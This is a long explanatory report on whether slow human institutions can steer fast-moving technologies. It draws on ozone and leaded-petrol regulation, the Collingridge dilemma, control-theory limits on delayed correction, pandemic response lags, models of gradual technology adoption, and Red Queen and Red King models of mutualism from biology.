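# Can slow human institutions steer fast-moving technologies? Historical analogies and their limits

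## What it means for a slow institution to steer a fast technology

Laws, treaties and customs usually change more slowly than the technologies they govern. A product can reach millions of homes while a legislature is still holding hearings on it. Scholars of law, economics and technology have long asked whether such slow institutions can steer fast technologies, and history offers examples on both sides. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a treaty to limit the gases in 1987, and *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) reports that chlorine in the air near the ground peaked in 1993. Leaded petrol went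 on sale in 1923, and workers in the factories that made the additive soon began to die, but the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, did not stop until 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

In both cases the rules came after the product, so lateness alone cannot explain why one effort took about two decades and the other most of a century. Yet the usual complaint is about lateness. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) takes the term "pacing problem" from the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 of a growing gap between how fast science moves and how fast legal and ethical oversight responds. On this view, a law on a new technology may be out of date before it takes effect.

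In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson takes a more hopeful view of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Rules lagged behind products, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But control mostly caught up, and industrial democracies have limited many of the harms that observers in the 1970s expected to go uncontrolled. If Parson is right, an institution can be late and still succeed, and the question is what distinguishes the late responses that worked.

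### Steering, and how to tell that it has happened

Steering a technology means changing its course towards a community's aims, compared with what would have happened without the effort. This comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe the world in which the effort was never made. Comparing the present with the past instead can badly mislead. In November 2026 NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reported that the year's ozone hole over Antarctica was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong ring of polar winds made it that large, and it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying gases had been as abundant as at their peak in 2000. Someone who knew only the ranking might wrongly conclude that the treaty limiting these gases had failed.

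Scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty. NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer* describes a computer simulation by Paul Newman and other atmospheric chemists in which emissions grew by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Chipperfield and colleagues doubt that comparison. They argue that governments would probably have acted by the middle of the century even without a treaty, as the damage mounted. They therefore estimated only what the treaty had achieved by 2013. They ran one model twice with the actual weather of those years, once with the measured gases and once with production growing by 3 per cent a year after 1987. Without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013. This result is much less dramatic than Newman's but firmer, because 26 years of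 unchecked growth is more plausible than 78. It still assumes that no other law would have slowed the gases in the meantime.

Few cases come with a model of this quality, and without one, apparent success can be a product of how the records were kept. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a textbook chapter on managing the economy, gives an example. Output and unemployment looked much steadier after the Second World War than before the First, and some economists credited governments, which had begun to manage them. Christina Romer then recalculated the postwar figures with the same defects as the older ones, and the postwar period looked almost as unstable as the earlier one.

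Steering a technology does not require stopping it, though people often confuse the two. People still own refrigerators and cars, but the refrigerators use different gases and the cars run on unleaded petrol. A complete ban counts as steering when a community wants none of the technology, but most communities want something more selective.

Adapting to a technology is also different from steering it, because adapting doesn't change the technology's course. If governments had responded to ozone loss with sunscreen and hats, people might have burned less, but CFC production would have kept rising.

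An institution can steer a technology without matching its speed. The Macmillan chapter compares economic policy to piloting a large ship. A ship turns long after the pilot moves the rudder, and a novice who forgets this turns too far, then overcorrects in the other direction. Pilots who look far enough ahead still reach port. A rule can also apply to something that changes more slowly than the product does. Parson points out that even a disruptive invention uses known materials and gives off known pollutants, so a limit on a pollutant can apply to engines that nobody has designed yet.

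### Institutions and the three parts of a lag

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies or customs that uphold them, such as a law, an agency, a treaty or a church discipline. The economist Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints" and included taboos, customs and codes of conduct alongside constitutions and property rights. This inquiry therefore covers a village that forbids a machine by custom as well as a parliament that licenses it. North also held that institutions change in small steps and that people devised them to reduce uncertainty. Some of their slowness is therefore part of their function, since nobody could plan a factory or a marriage around rules that changed every month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* quotes the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who made endurance part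 of the definition.

The lag is the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment a response takes effect. It has three parts: noticing, deciding and acting. Economists have long made a similar division. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who separated the delay before anyone recognises a need for action, the delay before anyone acts, and the delay before the action has an effect. Friedman measured from the moment the need arose. For technologies, the first sign is a more practical starting point, because historians can usually date a warning or a death but can disagree about when action became necessary.

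The parts can differ enormously in length. According to the Macmillan chapter, a central bank can decide on a new interest rate in less than a day but then waits about six months for the economy to respond. Changes to American taxes need the president and both houses of Congress, so the decision itself is slow. A slow institution can still respond quickly if it decides on the response in advance. When a recession cuts people's incomes, for example, their income tax falls without any new law, and spending on unemployment benefits rises as more people apply.

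Noticing a harm depends heavily on what kind of harm it is. In Parson's account, regulators have coped fairly well with new machines that do familiar kinds of damage. They have been slower with kinds of damage that science had not described before, such as smog formed by sunlight acting on exhaust, or pesticides building up in the bodies of animals. Even a scientific discovery may not be enough for institutions to notice a harm. Researchers had confirmed that greenhouse gases could matter to the climate two or three decades before the subject reached the policy agenda.

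The delay between a law and its effect may be beyond any legislature's control. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* explains that CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, and that more can still leak from old equipment. Factories can stop making a chemical decades before the damage fades, and either date could be described as when a ban "takes effect". When the dates are far apart, a fair account of a case needs both.

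### Doubling time, control points and lock-in

A ten-year lag is short for some technologies and far too long for others, depending on how much the problem grows in the meantime. This growth can be measured by the doubling time, which is the time a growing quantity, such as use, capability or harm, takes to double. An unpaid credit-card debt at a constant 24 per cent interest doubles in a little over three years and is more than eight times its original size after ten. In general, a quantity with doubling time *T* grows during a lag *L* by a factor of 2 to the power *L/T*, as long as the growth keeps its pace. Most growth eventually slows, when buyers or materials run out, so a doubling time describes only one phase of a technology's life.

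A control point is something that a technology needs in order to spread and that an institution can grant or withhold, such as a licence, a material, a site or a means of reproduction. Patients have to go through a pharmacy counter to get a prescription drug, so a rule that binds doctors and pharmacists reaches nearly every patient. A soup recipe has no control point, because anyone who has tasted the soup and owns a pot can copy it. A law against copying it would have to be enforced in every kitchen.

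Lock-in occurs when investment, habit and dependence make a technology hard to change. If a country agreed that another shape of plug was safer, it would still have to replace the sockets in every building and the plug on every lamp. Lock-in is also political. Parson observes that by the time regulators turn to a widely used product, companies and users already have an interest in keeping it. A longer lag therefore strengthens lock-in, because each year of delay gives more people a reason to object to a change.

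### Why biology comes into it

Some of the evidence on slow and fast partners comes from living things, so three terms need defining. In natural selection, an inherited trait that helps individuals leave more offspring becomes more common in the next generation. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a gardener who mows every week to keep weeds down eventually gets weeds that flower below the blades. In artificial selection, people choose which individuals breed, as when a farmer keeps seed from the best ears of wheat. Domestication usually means breeding a species under human control, although a definition proposed in 2025 drops the requirement of control.

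Mutualism is a relationship between two species that helps both survive or reproduce. Beans and clover, for example, house bacteria in their roots. The plant supplies sugar, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. A bacterium may divide within hours while its host takes months to set seed, so the bacteria can go through hundreds of generations for each one of the plant's. They could evolve to take the sugar and give little back. Yet the partnership has lasted for tens of millions of years, and this needs an explanation.

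This report uses biological cases because they are the longest record of slow parties living with fast-changing ones. Safety law for machines is about two centuries old and crop breeding about ten thousand years old, while partnerships between plants and microbes are far older than our species. Biologists can also repeat an experiment on bacteria many times, which is impossible with a historical event such as the ozone treaty.

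The analogy has gaps, some of them large. A plant has no aims, so it steers its bacteria only in a loose sense. Unlike bacteria, companies read draft laws and hire lobbyists. The biological record is also skewed towards success, because partnerships that broke down long ago have left few traces. Biology can supply mechanisms by which a slower party keeps its share of the benefit, but someone then has to check whether a human institution has anything that works the same way.

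### Four questions for every case

Cases as different as a treaty, a village custom and a field of cotton are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each.

Before controls began, ozone-destroying gases were increasing by 3.7 to 4 per cent a year, according to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*. At that rate they doubled every 18 or 19 years. Molina and Rowland gave their warning in 1974, and chlorine peaked in 1993, about one doubling time later. Had the gases doubled every year, they would have increased some 500,000-fold over those 19 years, and the treaty would almost certainly have come too late even with diplomats working at the same speed.

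**What control point did the institution hold?** Parson attributes much of nuclear power's safety record to the small number of plants and the competence of the organisations that run them. Governments have a comparable control point in research on dangerous organisms, because they can suspend public funding for it. Parson contrasts these cases with gene-editing kits, which were already on sale for about $200 when his article appeared. Once hobbyists can do the work at home, he argues, a government has to intervene earlier, in the research itself, or hope for the best.

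**Could the target adapt to the measure?** Pests evolve resistance to a poison. People and companies adapt in other ways, sometimes without intending to evade the measure. When cars use less fuel per mile, their owners drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. Researchers got round clumsy bans on cloning by slightly changing their methods. Even when the target is a chemical such as a CFC, which cannot adapt, its producers can. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) recounts that in 2018 scientists detected rising emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production should already have ended. The treaty's members found out only because scientists were still measuring the air.

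**Could the damage be undone?** Parson counts late control as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that no sudden collapse or irreversible change comes first. The ozone layer can recover, however slowly, as chlorine declines. Removing lead from petrol protected children born afterwards but could not help the people lead had already killed. A long lag does far more harm when the damage is irreversible, even if the eventual rule is just as strict.

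A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. Engineers could not calculate the risks of nuclear power with any precision, but regulators had a few known sites to inspect and could require several layers of protection at each. Parson regards the outcome as a success, but cautions that a few decades of experience may be too short a test for very rare and very destructive accidents.

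## Theories of delay: when a late response can still control growth

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the complaint about slow institutions a name, "cultural lag." He divided culture into a material part, such as machines and buildings, and an adaptive part, such as the laws and customs people use to live with them. He argued that the material part usually changes first and that people suffer until the adaptive part catches up. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories filled with dangerous machines from about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue under rules that judges had developed for small workshops, and they often lost. States began replacing those rules with automatic compensation only around 1910.

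The length of a delay depends on the institution as well as the technology. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884 and Britain passed a compensation law in 1897, though their factories used much the same equipment.

### The dilemma of control

Ogburn expected the law to catch up eventually. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it might fail to. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because people don't yet know what harm a new technology will do. By the time they know, the technology is costly and slow to change. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

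Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and much of his work was about remedies. Writers often cite the dilemma as if it made control hopeless, and Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. His main advice was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee every harm. He wanted societies to keep several options open so that they never depend on one. He also favoured designs that still work tolerably when a forecast turns out wrong, and many small units over a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure. A country with fifty small power stations, for example, can close a faulty one more easily than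 a country with two giant ones.

Following this advice can raise running costs, because large units are often cheaper to run. It also requires an institution that can act on what it learns. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of public control over AI, lists four requirements: a way to record evidence of a problem, access to someone with authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to make the change. An advisory panel doesn't meet these requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

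In his work on electric power networks, the historian Thomas Hughes argued that society has most influence on a technological system while the system is young. As it grows, it gathers specialised workers, factories, investors and customers who depend on it, and acquires what he called technological momentum. Momentum makes the system harder to change, but strong enough pressure can still change it. Hughes's own example was the American car industry after 1970, which moved towards smaller and cleaner cars when oil prices, foreign competitors and environmental campaigners all put pressure on it at once. Momentum is therefore a reason to apply more pressure, and to apply it to several parts of a system together.

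Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* takes the more hopeful view of regulation. Parson accepts a tension between knowledge and control but doubts that one always falls as the other rises, and he treats them as separate conditions that vary from case to case. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma at its worst, yet Parson counts it as a success because strong control made up for poor knowledge. Growth can even help the regulator. Parson writes that advocates of a pollution rule often lose the first round or two, but as cars multiply, it gets harder to claim that their exhaust is too slight to matter, and engineers meanwhile show that cleaner designs are affordable.

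Both conditions can be weak at once. The harm from smartphones depends on how millions of people choose to use them, which is hard to predict and police. Terms such as "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence" cover so many different activities that a rule for the whole category may miss the danger. Better knowledge doesn't always lead to restraint. Parson cites work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads officials to allow larger catches when the science is uncertain.

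Parson proposes that regulators act earlier on weaker evidence and have the power to tighten or loosen their rules later. He admits that this would move some authority from elected bodies to experts. His examples of success come mostly from environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies, and he chose them to illustrate types of problem, so they show that late control can work but not how often it does.

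### Is the gap really widening?

In describing the pacing problem, Gary Marchant argued that the gap between technology and law is growing. The Collingridge dilemma, by contrast, could arise even if technology never sped up. Marchant gave two reasons for the growing gap: legislators write rules for the technology of their day and then leave them unchanged, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. He did not think the problem was hopeless, and the book he edited with Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), devotes one of its main parts to solutions.

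*The Moral Check* (2026) restates the problem for AI as a contrast between exponential development and linear oversight. This contrast is hard to test because technology and law have no common unit. An engineer can count how often computing power doubles, but a count of statutes wouldn't tell us how well the law protects anyone, since one good rule may outlast many products. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) extends the pacing problem to robots and other machines with AI. It acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence of general-purpose AI at work in such machines, so its argument is about the future.

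Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, objects to the idea that law lags behind technology. If everyone believes that law must always trail behind, lawmakers have an excuse to do nothing, and inventors seem to work where no law yet applies. But law helps create technologies through patents, research funding and liability rules. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that an inventor could patent a living bacterium, two years before the first drug made by genetic engineering went on sale.

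The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses asked what the law has to catch up with. Most law still works when a new product appears; stealing a new kind of phone is still theft. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she identified four ways in which technical change can cause trouble. A new activity may need its own rule, an existing rule may be unclear when applied to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. Some of these problems don't require a new statute. A court can decide, for example, whether a park's ban on "vehicles" covers electric scooters. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites her alongside Marchant for the "structural inability" of law to keep up, but her categories seem more like a list of problems that can be fixed. Some can be fixed much faster than others, so a single figure for how far the law is behind would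 mean little.

### Slow layers and the power to constrain

The American writer Stewart Brand saw slowness as a source of power. In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) he described a healthy civilisation as a set of layers that change at different speeds. These pace layers are, from fastest to slowest, fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Innovation happens in the fast layers, which get the attention. The slow layers preserve what works and constrain the faster ones.

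In 1846 Parliament made a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches the standard for most new lines in Great Britain, and engineers have built locomotives to fit it ever since. This is a lasting constraint on the technology, but it is weak evidence of steering. A wider track had performed better in trials, and the narrower one won mainly because companies had already laid far more of it.

CFCs fit Brand's scheme less well than railways do. Makers of spray cans and refrigerators, who belong to one of his fastest layers, damaged the ozone layer, part of his slowest, within a few decades. Brand knew that fast layers can do this, and his scheme describes how a healthy society works rather than how every society does. Slow layers can restrain fast ones that have to go through them, but CFCs had no such control point. A locomotive cannot run without track, whereas companies needed nothing from the ozone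 layer to sell spray cans. Biologists have found a related advantage, called the Red King effect, in some models of cooperation, where the slower-evolving partner gets the larger share of the benefit.

### How late is too late?

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, gives an exact answer to this question for one simple case. Suppose a problem of size *x* grows at a rate *a*. If its doubling time is *T*, then *a* is 0.69 divided by *T* (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). An institution pushes the problem down in proportion to its size, with a strength *k*, but it acts on what the size was one lag, *L*, ago. The rate at which the problem changes is then:

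*x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − L)*

If *k* is 1 per year, the institution removes the problem at a yearly rate equal to the problem's size one lag ago. Mathematicians call this model the Hayes equation and use it as the standard test case for theories of delay, according to *Generalised Lyapunov-Razumikhin techniques for scalar state-dependent delay differential equations* (2017).

Without a lag, any correction stronger than the growth works. With a lag, the correction can also be too strong. The institution goes on cutting after the problem has shrunk and so overshoots its target. It then eases off too late, and each swing is larger than the last. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the longest lag that a correction of strength *k* can tolerate:

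*L = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)*

This limit is close to 1/*a* when *k* is just above *a*, and it falls towards zero as *k* rises. Gentle corrections can therefore work with the longest delays, but no correction of this kind works once the lag *L* reaches 1/*a*. Since *a* is 0.69/*T*, the lag must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, a period in which the problem grows by a factor of about 2.7.

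We can derive the limit by assuming that *k* is only slightly larger than *a* and looking for a solution proportional to *e^(st)*, which shrinks if *s* is negative and grows if *s* is positive. Putting this into the equation gives *s = a − k e^(−sL)*. When *s* is close to zero, *e^(−sL)* is roughly 1 − *sL*, so *s* is roughly −(*k* − *a*)/(1 − *aL*). The problem therefore shrinks if *aL* is below 1, but if *aL* is a little above 1, *s* is positive and the problem keeps growing even though the correction is nominally stronger than the growth.

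The table applies these formulas to a problem that doubles every year, so that *a* is 0.69 per year.

| Lag | Growth during the lag | *aL* | Corrections that work (*k*, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 0.17 | 0.69 to about 5.85 |
| 1 year | 2 times | 0.69 | 0.69 to about 1.16 |
| 3 years | 8 times | 2.08 | none |

With a lag of one year, an institution can control the growth, but it has to judge the strength of its correction well. A correction twice as strong as the growth would be too strong. With a lag of three years, no correction works, whatever its strength, because the institution is always responding to a problem that may since have grown eightfold.

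Ozone-destroying gases had a doubling time of 18 or 19 years, so the limit on delay would have been about 26 or 27 years. The actual lag from warning to peak was 19 years. This fits the view that the treaty came in time, though the comparison is rough because governments were phasing the gases out rather than adjusting them in proportion to the damage.

### Ways around the limit

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to an institution that responds only to the size of the problem one lag ago. More elaborate methods can tolerate longer lags, for instance by also responding to how fast the problem is growing. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report an upper limit of 2/*a*, or about 2.9 doubling times, for a fixed linear method that must work at every lag from zero up to its maximum. An institution using such a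 method with a three-year lag would still narrowly fail to control a problem that doubles every year.

Prediction can remove the limit in theory. In Kunisch and Rodrigues's method, the controller estimates how large the problem will be when today's decision takes effect, and responds to that estimate. The estimate has to include earlier decisions that have not taken effect yet, or the controller will order the same cut twice. This works if the growth rate and the lag are known exactly, but small errors compound. Suppose a government believes that a problem doubles every year when it doubles every 0.9 years. Over three years, the government will expect eightfold growth and get tenfold. Over ten years, it will expect about a thousandfold and get more than two thousandfold.

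A standing limit removes much of the need to predict growth. If a licensing office allows only a hundred new machines a year, the number of machines cannot double every year for long, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. People recognised the risk and decided how to respond before the growth began. The limit needs a control point, in this case the licence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, make a formal case for rules of this kind. In their model, a firm may know more than the regulator about a technology's dangers, and it may care too little about the harm or gain too much from success. The firm's expansion of the technology is irreversible, and both sides learn as the technology grows and as time passes. The policy that guarantees the regulator the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator revises the cap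 as evidence arrives. A firm that stays below the cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it keeps the option of stopping if bad news comes. With a finite number of possible technology levels, the cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The result assumes perfect enforcement, which few real agencies can manage.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes thresholds that would trigger policy changes before disruption becomes entrenched. Unemployment benefits that rise automatically in a recession work on a similar principle.

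### What the Covid-19 epidemic adds

Epidemics are a hard test of these ideas because they grow quickly and governments learn of infections late. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, modelled governments as controllers with a delay. People were usually tested only after serious symptoms appeared, laboratories took days to report, and officials took another two to four days to decide and act. The total delay was about nine to twelve days, while infections were doubling every four to six days just before lockdown.

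One of the two strategies Casella examined was mitigation, in which a government tries to hold infections at a level hospitals can manage. Because the effects of each measure were so uncertain, he wanted a margin for error, and he calculated that the delay would have to be under about a quarter of the doubling time, or about a sixth of the theoretical limit of 1.44 doubling times. He cautioned that no theorem rules out every other policy, but the figure suggests that a controller who has to allow for mistakes can tolerate much less delay than the theoretical limit.

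He was more hopeful about suppression, in which a government imposes measures strong enough to make infections fall and keeps them in place. In all four countries he studied (China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom), the delay was longer than 1.44 doubling times, yet lockdown stopped the growth, though only barely in the United Kingdom. Cases still rose substantially because of the delay. In Italy, the number of known active cases peaked at eight times its level when the lockdown began.

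The equation allows for this too. If the institution corrects the problem that doubles every year after a three-year lag, with a strength of 3 per year, the problem peaks at about ten times its original size and reaches zero about two years and eight months after the corrections begin. In the equation it then falls below zero and swings ever more widely, which is why the table lists no workable correction. Falling below zero means cutting too much if *x* is pollution above a target, but if *x* is the number of infected people, the outbreak ends at zero. The delay limit therefore applies to holding something at a chosen level, and a community that wants none of it can succeed after a longer delay if it can act forcefully enough. Most communities want to keep a technology and change how people use it, so the limit matters more for them.

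Institutions fit the equation loosely in other ways. Growth rarely keeps a constant pace. Parliaments act in occasional large steps, not in proportion to the latest figures. People also respond without waiting for orders. In China and France, infections slowed well before lockdown could have had any effect, possibly because people were frightened. Lags change too, since a disaster may push a legislature to act in weeks on a bill it has ignored for years. *Generalised Lyapunov-Razumikhin techniques* explains that when the delay depends on the state of the system, some solutions swing back and forth forever but stay within bounds. The figure of 1.44 is most useful as a warning that an institution expecting to respond several doubling times late should not rely on step-by-step correction.

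### Enough responses for the problem

An institution that acts quickly can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a regulator faces twelve possible disturbances and has three responses, and that under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. However well the regulator chooses, at least four outcomes (twelve divided by three) will remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator would need twelve responses.

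An agency that can only permit or ban may still succeed under Ashby's law if different disturbances lead to the same outcome. Petrol engines differ in many ways, but the lead in their exhaust comes from lead in the fuel, so one rule about fuel covers them all. Regulators can also reduce the variety they face by requiring standard designs, or gain more responses by letting inspectors use their judgement. Neither is easy when a technology has no clear boundary, which is one reason Parson puts artificial intelligence and nanotechnology among the hard cases. Nobody can count the possible states of a real industry, so Ashby's law is more useful for identifying badly designed rules than for predicting whether a good one will succeed.

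### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

Instead of trying to catch up with a growing problem, a society might slow a technology's adoption while it learns whether there is a problem at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this choice and concludes that adoption should be gradual, and that a faster-improving technology should sometimes spread more slowly. The summary of the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) includes an important condition missing from the earlier summary, that the possible damage must be large.

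In the model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be seriously harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance that disaster strikes now, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the value of what it would then lose.

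Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, disaster strikes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

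Faster improvement justifies more patience because it makes a permanent mistake more harmful. At the example's discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, while one that grows by 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500 times. The planner also counts the technology's benefits further into the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of them. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

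Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Many harms become visible only when people use a technology, and then some early use is worthwhile for the information it gives. They accept that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They also find that private firms will usually adopt too early, because the firms bear only part of the damage. A government could tax each sector according to the harm its firms ignore, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

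The planner in the model responds without delay, so every sector that can go back does so the moment disaster strikes. A real government would need time to notice the disaster and agree on what to do, and more sectors might become locked in in the meantime. In the model, when damage is large, a higher chance of being locked in is a reason to adopt more slowly. A society that knows its institutions are slow therefore has more reason for caution at the start.

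## Partners that evolve at different speeds: models and experiments from biology

When two species are enemies, the one that evolves faster usually has the advantage. A virus can change its coat many times within the life of one animal, and the animal's descendants then need a new defence. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen named such contests after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet on average their fitness, or success at surviving and reproducing, doesn't improve.

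Partners in a mutualism also have a conflict, because each would gain by giving less while the other kept giving. In *The Red King Effect*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann (2003) used game theory and found that the slower-evolving partner is likely to end up with the larger share of the benefit, the reverse of the Red Queen effect.

The University of Washington news release *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) illustrates the idea with ants and lycaenid butterfly caterpillars. The ants protect the caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants a sugary secretion. If the caterpillars offer little food, some ants may evolve to look for it elsewhere, which pushes the caterpillars to offer more. Otherwise the ants eventually evolve to accept less. Bergstrom said that fast-evolving species "give in more to pressure".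 He cautioned that nobody yet knew how important the effect was in nature, and he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution for its own sake.

### A game between a slow species and a fast one

A small game shows where the slower species' advantage comes from and when it disappears. Each individual is either generous or selfish towards a partner from the other species. "Generous" and "selfish" describe how much it gives, not its motives. The table shows an individual's payoff in units of fitness.

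| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Individual is generous | 3 | 1 |
| Individual is selfish | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a share *p* of the other species is generous. A selfish individual then gets 5*p* on average, and a generous one gets 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The selfish individual does better when 5*p* is more than 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is more than one third. Below one third, the generous individual does better, because the risk of a deadlock, in which two selfish partners both get nothing, is too high.

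In Bergstrom and Lachmann's type of model, the strategy that pays better spreads within each species, at a speed proportional to its advantage. Let *x* be the generous share of the slow species and *y* the generous share of a species that evolves eight times as fast. For the payoffs in the table, the two shares change as follows:

*x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y)*

*y′ = 8y(1 − y)(1 − 3x)*

If both species start at 30 per cent generous, generous individuals do better than selfish ones in both, so both generous shares begin to rise. The fast species passes one third while the slow one is still at about 30 per cent. From then on, selfish individuals do better in the slow species because they have enough generous partners to exploit. The slow species becomes entirely selfish and ends with 5, while the fast one becomes entirely generous and ends with 1.

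When 60 per cent are generous at the start, the result is the opposite. Selfish individuals do better in both species at first, and by the time the slow species has fallen to about 58 per cent generous, the fast one has fallen to one third. The slow species now faces mostly selfish partners, so its generous members do better. It ends up entirely generous, with a payoff of 1 to the fast species' 5.

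Speed is therefore a handicap when both sides are under pressure to concede and an advantage when both can take more. With these payoffs, the slower species comes out ahead from only about 40 per cent of possible starting points. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's original version, two generous partners got 1.5 each, a selfish individual with a generous partner got 2 while the partner got 1, and two selfish ones got nothing. A selfish individual then does better than a generous one only when more than two thirds of the other species is generous, and the slower species comes out ahead from about 60 per cent of starting points. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) explain in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that, in general, when both species face the same payoffs, the slower species is favoured if this threshold is above one half and the faster if it is below.

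These percentages are calculated as if every starting point were equally likely. That assumption simplifies the mathematics but has no basis in the history of any real partnership. Using the Red King effect to predict an outcome requires knowing roughly where the two parties began.

### The slow host as first mover

In this game, individuals meet random members of the other species. Many symbiont populations instead stay inside one host for many generations, which strengthens the host's position. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models hosts that each have their own population of symbionts. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the host, the result is the same as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts reply.

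The payoffs in the table show why this helps the host. Symbionts in a generous host evolve to be selfish, because they get 5 instead of 3, and the host is left with 1. Symbionts in a selfish host evolve to be generous, because they get 1 instead of nothing, and the host gets 5. Selfish hosts therefore leave more offspring and take over. The host's advantage no longer depends on how generous the two species were at the start.

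Slowness works here as a commitment. In a book chapter also called *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) write that slow evolution "ties the hands of a species" and so lets it bargain more effectively. Similarly, when two cars are heading for each other, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gains an advantage because only the other driver can still swerve.

Damore and Gore also found that moving first is a handicap between enemies. A player of rock, paper, scissors who always has to show a hand first will lose to any opponent who is watching. Whether slowness is an advantage therefore depends on whether the parties can gain from each other. Many real relationships are partly cooperative and partly hostile.

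### Group size, rewards and the meaning of speed

The advantage can also shift to the faster species when more individuals take part. Gokhale and Traulsen extended Bergstrom and Lachmann's game to groups of twenty, in which one generous individual was enough to produce the benefit and generous individuals shared the burden of providing it. Selfishness was then the better strategy whenever more than about 6 per cent of individuals were generous, since somebody in the group would probably contribute anyway. With the same eightfold difference in evolutionary speed, most starting points now led to a result that favoured the faster species.

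Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added to a group game a reward that grows with the number of cooperating individuals. The faster species got the larger share without the reward, but the slower species got it once the reward was large enough. The game in the table can show why. If two generous partners got 4.5 each instead of 3, the threshold for selfishness would rise from one third to two thirds, and the slower species would win from most starting points.

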